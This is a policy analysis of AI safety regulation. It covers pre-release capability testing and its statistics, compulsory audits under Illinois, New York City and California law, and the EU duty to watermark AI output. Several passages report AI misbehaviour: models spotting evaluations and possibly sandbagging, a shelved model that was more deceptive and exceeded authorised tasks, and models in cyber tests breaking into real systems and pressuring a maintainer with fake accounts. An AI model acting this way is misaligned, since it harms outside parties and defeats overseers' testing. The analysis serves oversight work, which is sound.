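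The bill went to committee, but interest in testing grew during 2026. In September Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop releases. Officials with that power would have to decide which models are safe enough to release. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents showed that models needed more examination before deployment. In October Roll Call published *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that they were preparing bills to require independent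 testing.

### What must be true of a test on a finished model

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) criticize this premise. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for harms that can't be tested directly, such as starting an epidemic, try to get the model to do those tasks, and hold it back if it succeeds. A model's failure at these tasks is evidence of safety only if three assumptions hold.

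Treating safety tests as proof that a model lacks dangerous capabilities assumes that the evaluators have thought of every serious route to harm. The EU code names four risks that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells developers to look for other risks and to do some open-ended testing. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, provided they can find every route an attacker could find. They are less hopeful about a model acting on its own, which may find routes that no human considered.

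Failing a stand-in task proves that a model can't do the dangerous task only if every model that can do the dangerous task would also pass the stand-in. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can break into a company by asking it to find flaws in the company's software. A model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to give it a password.

Evaluators must also bring out the model's best performance. They call this elicitation, and it includes better instructions, additional training, more time to reason, and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a set of exercises called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common kind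 of software flaw. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. Against human attackers, evaluators only need to elicit more from the model than the attackers can. The EU code similarly requires developers to at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using a version of the model that has no safety training and so does not refuse, or by training the model for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, because attackers can then repeat everything the evaluators did and go on improving the scaffolding for years.

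Evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what an autonomous model can do, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when they have reached it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that its methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Barnett and Thiergart expect one improvement, since models that developers train to work as agents may depend less on scaffolding, which would leave testers with less to get wrong.

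### What must be true to forecast the next model

Some models may be dangerous before release, because someone could steal them or because they could act against their developer from inside. Testing these models just before release is too late, so developers look for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find a precursor. The EU code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones.

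Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this method. Three are harder versions of the assumptions about finished models. Evaluators must foresee how a model that does not exist yet could cause harm, choose stand-in tasks that measure the precursors, and elicit the precursors fully.

The precursors must also be necessary for the dangerous ability. This is plausible in some cases, since a model will probably write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers understand too little about how abilities arise to be sure that they always arise in a set order. If a model acquires the dangerous ability without the precursor, testing for the precursor gives no warning.

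Even if the precursor ability appears before the dangerous one, the gap between them has to be large enough for a test to fall inside it. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in training compute, and the dangerous ability needs only three times as much compute as the precursor, one test can find neither ability and the next can find both. Better training methods narrow the gap further. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Epoch AI estimated, a fourfold gap closes in about nine months without any additional compute. Barnett and Thiergart add that the two abilities may arrive together if both depend on a third improvement, such as better general reasoning.

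The remaining assumptions are that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including compute, data, algorithms and training set-up, and that they can use this information to forecast capabilities accurately. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. They are sceptical about the forecasts because nobody had a track record of making them. They quote Sam Altman on predicting what a model will be able to do: "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us."

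### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They would have development stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

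Declaring a test's assumptions would take little effort and would be useful. A regulator learns little from a report that testers found no dangerous capability. If the report also states that this result assumes attackers cannot retrain the model, the regulator knows to treat the result as void when the model leaks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), finished about eight months after the paper, already requires part of this. Before release, signatories must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a detailed justification for regarding the risks as acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The code's glossary also addresses stand-in tasks by requiring evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. It suggests that developers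 document how the test environment differs from the real world. Signatories do not have to list all the assumptions behind the tests or have an outside expert approve the justification before release. The section on audits discusses how independent reviewers could do that work.

The second half of the proposal is much harder to adopt. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict version would stop frontier development at once. That may be the right policy, and some people at their institute would welcome it, but a legislature ought to vote on it openly rather than impose it through a documentation rule. If a lenient version accepts any reasonable-sounding paragraph as a justification, companies will copy the paragraph that was accepted last time. Barnett and Thiergart don't specify who would choose the experts or how those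 experts would judge what counts as a very high probability.

The code takes a middle course by requiring developers to leave a safety margin for errors such as under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This is sensible, but to choose the size of the margin, a developer needs some idea of how far its tests fall short. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, a margin that doubled or even tripled the first result would have been much too small.

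### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. If p is its true chance of success on each attempt, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The usual statistical convention is to rule out values of p that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03

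A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts with the same model has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The number of tests needed to rule this out rises quickly:

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance that someone with 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
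|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks and scarce materials for each attempt, so a 3 per cent success rate is less useful to them. A legislature could therefore reasonably accept 100 clean trials for one danger but not for another.

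Running more trials reduces sampling error but not error caused by the test set-up. Thousands more attempts with GPT-4 Turbo's original set-up would have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise without revealing the 71 per cent result.

A search that finds no dangerous capability is more reassuring the more often it would find one that existed. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a capability. If their methods would detect it 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17 per cent. If their methods would detect it only 30 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 41 per cent. Evaluators seldom know their detection rate, but they can estimate it by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether colleagues can bring it out. A search with a known detection rate gives more evidence of absence than Barnett and Thiergart's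 papers suggest, although they are right that tests cannot set a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) extend the contrast with crash tests in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Physics implies that a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will withstand slower ones, but no comparable theory connects a language model's answers on one set of questions to its answers on another. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, yet still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using it.

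A large random sample of real conversations predicts the average failure rate in similar conversations, even without a theory of why the model fails, so they go too far in concluding that no benchmark of any size can indicate how a model will behave in future. Their objection is much more serious for the dangers that capability evaluations address, because an attacker doesn't pick requests at random and keeps looking for the ones the testers missed.

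### Different testers, different results

Two competent testers can get very different results from what is nominally the same model, contrary to what Article 55 assumes about standardised protocols. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better scaffolding, more computing time or a different selection of the problems. The released model was also not identical to the one OpenAI had announced. Each of these differences can arise in a safety test too. If a law had set a limit at 20 per cent, o3 would have exceeded it in OpenAI's test but not in Epoch AI's.

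Developers also differ in how they elicit capabilities from their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about their tests with the requirements of the EU code. One reported practice was to count a task as solved if the model solved it within five attempts. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 14 per cent chance over five, so a reader who doesn't know which figure a company used can misjudge the model's success rate by a factor of almost five.

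Models can also recognise tests. The EU code's glossary definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Noticing a test only matters if it changes the model's behaviour, but a tester who sees good behaviour can't easily tell whether the model's suspicion caused it.

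Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave, so a model's awareness of being tested affects them most directly. It affects capability evaluations only if the model also deliberately underperforms. Additional training can sometimes overcome this, since a model rewarded for finding known software flaws will tend to show that it can find them. This training needs examples, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and there are none for kinds of attack that humans have not yet discovered.

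### A release that tests stopped

Safety tests sometimes find problems, and companies sometimes act on them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

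OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship product because of safety tests, which is good evidence against the cynical view that such tests are only for show. But those tests found a fault, and the premise concerns tests that find none, so the decision is not evidence that a model that passes is safe. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many faults of the same kind went undetected in the models it did release.

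OpenAI also applied its own standards, which a company can change. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with the code's signatories in July and said they could use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

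### Tests that reached real systems

A law that requires testing also assumes that the testing is safe, and this premise can fail. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

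In July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

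Good elicitation makes such accidents worse. To find out what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time, and the EU code tells developers to do much of this. In the British test, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were turned off. If the barrier around a test like that fails, outside systems are exposed to the most dangerous version of the model. Testers also want a model to treat the test as real, so that its behaviour is informative, but a realistic test makes it harder for the model to tell a practice target from a real network. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models treated real systems as part of an exercise, which is the opposite failure to sandbagging.

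The laws are uneven in how they cover models that reach outside systems during a test. The EU code requires isolated environments around models, but mainly to stop a model from copying itself out. It also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report of Anthropic's incidents. It covers deaths and injuries, harm on the scale of its definition of catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The deception provision also excludes anything that happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. This exclusion is reasonable while the test stays contained, since developers would otherwise have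 to report every successful test. A legislature could keep the exclusion but end it when a model reaches a system outside the test.

### What a test result can support

If a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, a regulator can justifiably require safeguards or delay the release. Doing so does not rely on the doubtful premise that tests can prove a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The regulator should still ask how closely the test resembled real conditions, since a model that breaks into an undefended practice network may fail against a company whose staff are watching for intrusions.

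A test that finds no dangerous capability can support temporary permission. The EU code comes close to this by requiring developers to update their report when a model gains new tools or more computing power for reasoning, or when better testing methods cast doubt on the old results. Developers generally have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. According to Uuk, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that information about how people use a model complements pre-release tests.

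The code lets a developer skip the independent evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One of the conditions is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks. This gives negative results too much weight. Elicitation can move a score from 5 to 71 per cent, so equal scores are weak evidence of equal danger. The code partly addresses this problem by asking for a wide safety margin and by excluding models with known differences that could raise the risk.

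SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, so the wording of a safety claim matters. No existing test can establish that a model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", because that claim covers every user and every future method. A developer can defend the narrower statement that its testers made 100 attempts, with named tools and the safeguards off, and that none succeeded. A statute can require this narrower kind of statement by making developers report the number of attempts, the best result and the elicitation methods. It should not let a developer use that statement as a complete defence if someone later gets the model to do what the testers could not.

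## Independent audits of AI developers

AI developers run most of their safety tests themselves and write the rules for what happens after a bad result. In an independent audit, an outside firm examines whether the company did what the law and its own documents required. Illinois was the first American state to require such audits of the largest frontier developers, the companies that train models above a compute threshold set in law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Much of the bill's text comes from the California and New York laws, but neither of those has an equivalent requirement.

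### What the Illinois statute requires

SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires some AI developers to hire a third party every year "to perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It begins on 1 January 2028 (a year after the Act takes effect) or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

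The audit covers only Section 10, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty in Section 15 to report a serious incident within 72 hours, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general.

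The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. The Act does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor or expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

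Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may make them read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
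- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given those staff enough power
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and state officials have no right to see the unredacted version. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework is a violation, so an auditor's finding can lead to a fine.

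### Following a framework and being safe

An audit of this kind checks the company's conduct against its promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework that testers will make 100 attempts at a dangerous task before each release, and that a senior committee will meet if more than five succeed. The auditor can count the attempts in the records and ask for the committee's minutes. If the testers stopped at 60, the auditor reports a deviation. The company still complied if they made all 100 attempts with tools too poor to show what the model could do.

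If a second company promises only "appropriate testing", its auditor will struggle to find a breach, even though its model may be more dangerous than the first company's. The company that promised more is more likely to receive a bad report and a fine, which gives every developer a reason to promise less. Publication of the framework partly limits this. The framework must address ten listed topics, and a developer that materially changes it must publish a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a developer weakens a promise.

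Specialist lawyers describe the duty differently. Morrison Foerster writes of "safety audits of frontier AI models", while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them "compliance audits", which fits the Act's text better. The Act treats outside assessment of the model itself separately and does not require it. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report published with each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently report no outside involvement and still pass its audit.

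A compliance audit is still worth having, because a company racing a competitor to release a model may be tempted to skip a test it promised. An audit could also do more than Illinois requires. Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers declare the assumptions behind their safety tests, and an auditor could check several of these. If a test result depends on nobody stealing the model and retraining it, the auditor can examine the security around the model. If it depends on the testers having brought out the model's best performance, the auditor can give a second team two weeks to get better results. The Illinois audit would cover the list of assumptions if the developer's framework committed it to making one, but the Act does not require that commitment.

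### What has to be true for the audit to work

The Illinois provision assumes that qualified auditors exist, that they have an agreed standard to audit against, that they get enough access, and that following a framework reduces risk.

Only a handful of companies are likely to need an audit, so a few competent firms would be enough. Qualified people are more likely to be in short supply. Those who know how developers train and test frontier models often learned it at those companies, and some will still own shares in them. The premise about auditors is probably true for checking records and procedures, but more doubtful for judging whether a test was sound.

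The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are written rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the result. Much of this carries over to AI; for example, an auditor can sample a developer's test records much as they would a company's invoices. But the accounting rules do not cover how hard testers should try to elicit a dangerous ability or what evidence shows that a safeguard works, so two auditors could follow them and reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

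The auditor's access is also open to dispute. The Act mentions "materials" and lists documents as an example, but not a right to run the model. An auditor who wants to repeat a test would have to argue that the model is a material and that using it is reasonably necessary. There is good reason to restrict copying, since the files may describe how to make a weapon or where a company's defences are weak, but the restrictions also make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding if the developer contests it months later.

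Hardly any direct evidence supports or contradicts the belief that following a framework reduces risk, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's internal standards can stop a release. How much protection a framework gives depends on what the developer put in it, which the auditor has no duty to judge.

### Auditors hired before the standards

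The federal government has arranged for auditors to start sooner. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety". By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

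The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies must have the standards they will be audited against. An auditor who begins in December can examine what the company does, but has no agreed minimum to compare it with. The auditor may also advise on the standards and then judge the company against them, which makes it awkward to report later that the standards were too weak. Because the standards are internal, each company could choose a different minimum, so good reports on two companies would not mean the same thing.

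On a more charitable reading, an auditor hired early can warn a company that a proposed control would be impossible to check, and a gap of one month would do little harm if the audit itself came later. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A pledge to "monitor model safety" also goes further than the Illinois audit, and it relies more heavily on the premise that an auditor can tell whether a model is safe.

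### New York City's hiring audits

The longest American experience with compulsory AI audits comes from a narrower law, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

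Unlike the Illinois audit, this one has a number at its centre, the impact ratio. It is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. That is the cut-off in the federal "eighty percent rule" (or four-fifths rule), from which the city took the ratio. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

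The impact ratio can be misleading. Suppose 20 more women applied without stating their sex, and none of them advanced. The women's selection rate is then 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio falls to 0.67, but the published figure, which leaves them out, is still 0.8. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. A tool could put 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women above the median, for a ratio of 1, while its top 20 contained 15 men and 5 women. If the employer interviews only those 20, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

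Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the researchers concluded that the tools could often fall below the four-fifths threshold once they accounted for the applicants missing from the data. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. As in Illinois, people treated a limited audit as a much broader verdict. News coverage had described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

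### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. They then checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

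| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies could use the same software but give its scores different weight, so that only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one.

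Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers withheld bad results, but their figures are what one would expect if employers did.

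The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The later count by Gerchick and colleagues used a different method and also found few audits, so the students probably did not overlook most of them.

### Who checks the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

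Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 were breaches. But two public bodies read the same documents and reached very different counts, which casts doubt on the premise that others can check an audit. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

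The department also relied on complaints but received few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified.

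Illinois avoids some of these problems. Its thresholds for compute and revenue leave a company much less room to decide that the law does not apply. The state will also publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. An Illinois auditor works for the company that built the model, whereas New York employers usually lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's model. But calculating a selection rate is far easier than judging whether a safeguard against bioweapons is adequate, and the Comptroller still questioned the work of New York's auditors.

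Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the New York rules left auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Illinois Act settles part of the access question but gives auditors little help in choosing or interpreting evidence.

### Whether a mandate creates the profession

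Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that professions develop only when somebody needs them, and that once companies have to buy audits, firms will train auditors, compare methods and settle on standards. Wright and colleagues note that New York's law created a market for auditors, "following practices in accounting".

The history of accounting supports only part of this reply. New York State began licensing certified public accountants in 1896, decades before the Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to have audited accounts, so Congress could rely on an existing profession. The standards did come later. In 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented much of its inventory, which its auditors had never physically checked. American accountants adopted "generally accepted auditing standards" in the late 1940s. Congress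 did not create a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies until 2002, after Enron collapsed.

A law can require audits before there are agreed standards, but the standards may emerge only after years and a scandal. Financial auditors also have an easier task, because they can count the goods in a warehouse or ask a bank to confirm a balance. An AI auditor has no comparable way to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Investors have a strong reason to demand honest accounts because false ones can lose them money, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers or shareholders.

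Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Wright and colleagues cite studies of pollution audits in which third-party auditors reported false data. One of these, by Duflo and colleagues (2013), was a field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Illinois has kept the arrangement in which companies choose and pay their own auditors, although it bans fees that depend on the result.

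New York's experience fits this mixed picture. Its mandate produced dozens of audit reports within 16 months, so auditors did appear, but it did not produce a reliable way to tell a good audit from a bad one.

### California's attempt to build the profession first

California has started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject. AB 1405, introduced in February 2025, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. BABL AI, which sells audits, backed the bill at a committee hearing and stands to gain if customers trust registered auditors more.

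The other law, SB 813, creates a class of officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or fail to follow appropriate standards, which Illinois lacks. To help identify those standards, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

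SB 813 does not require developers to be audited, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is a cautious way to treat an unproven method, because a court can give the audit as much weight as its quality deserves. California was less cautious about companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that another new law, SB 1119, makes independent child-safety audits compulsory for their operators.

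The Illinois and California laws could complement each other, since Illinois requires audits and California is developing criteria for who is qualified to perform them. But California's criteria are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement takes effect. Unless California finishes early, developers subject to the Illinois law may have to choose their first auditors without the criteria.

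## The EU duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act closely resembles the invented clause about detectable outputs. It requires companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

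### What the provision demands

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defined the four qualities. A solution is effective if it finds the provider's marks and so lets people tell AI output from other content. It is reliable if it does this accurately under normal conditions, and robust if it still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if detection works regardless of which company's system made the content and which marking technique the company chose.

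The words "as far as this is technically feasible" limit the duty to what technology allows. The European Commission takes this to mean currently available technology, so no provider has to invent a method. Feasibility doesn't depend on the particular company's resources, although the cost of a solution counts.

The qualifier applies only to the four qualities. The duty to mark the output and make it detectable is in a separate sentence with no qualifier, which implies that some mark is always possible. But a three-word caption is too short to hide a dependable signal in. The guidelines solve this by excluding source code, single words, captions and similar short outputs from the duty. Providers may also leave a fleeting real-time scene in a video game unmarked if marking it isn't feasible and the players know that AI is generating it.

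The provision achieves its aim only if marks survive ordinary use, detectors rarely make mistakes, and people who intend to deceive others use systems that mark their output. If marks are fragile or detectors are inaccurate, the qualifier may spare the company a fine, but the public still can't tell which content is AI-generated.

### How a text watermark works

Software can imperceptibly alter the millions of pixels in a picture, but plain text has nothing comparable, so its watermark has to lie in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software then draws one at random using those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" could follow and the choice hardly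 matters to the reader.

A watermark uses these choices. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes one simple method. Software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before drawing the next token. Because the lists change with every new token, the text doesn't favour any particular words.

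A detector that holds the key repeats the sorting for each token and counts the green ones. Chance alone would make about half of them green, so a large excess is evidence of the watermark. A standard measure of the excess is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary, typically one half. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

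Suppose 60 per cent of the tokens are green. In a text of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, G is 120, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and z = 20 ÷ √50 = 2.83. In a text of 50 tokens, G is 30, compared with an expected 25, and z is 1.41. Chance would produce a share of at least 60 per cent much more often in the shorter text.

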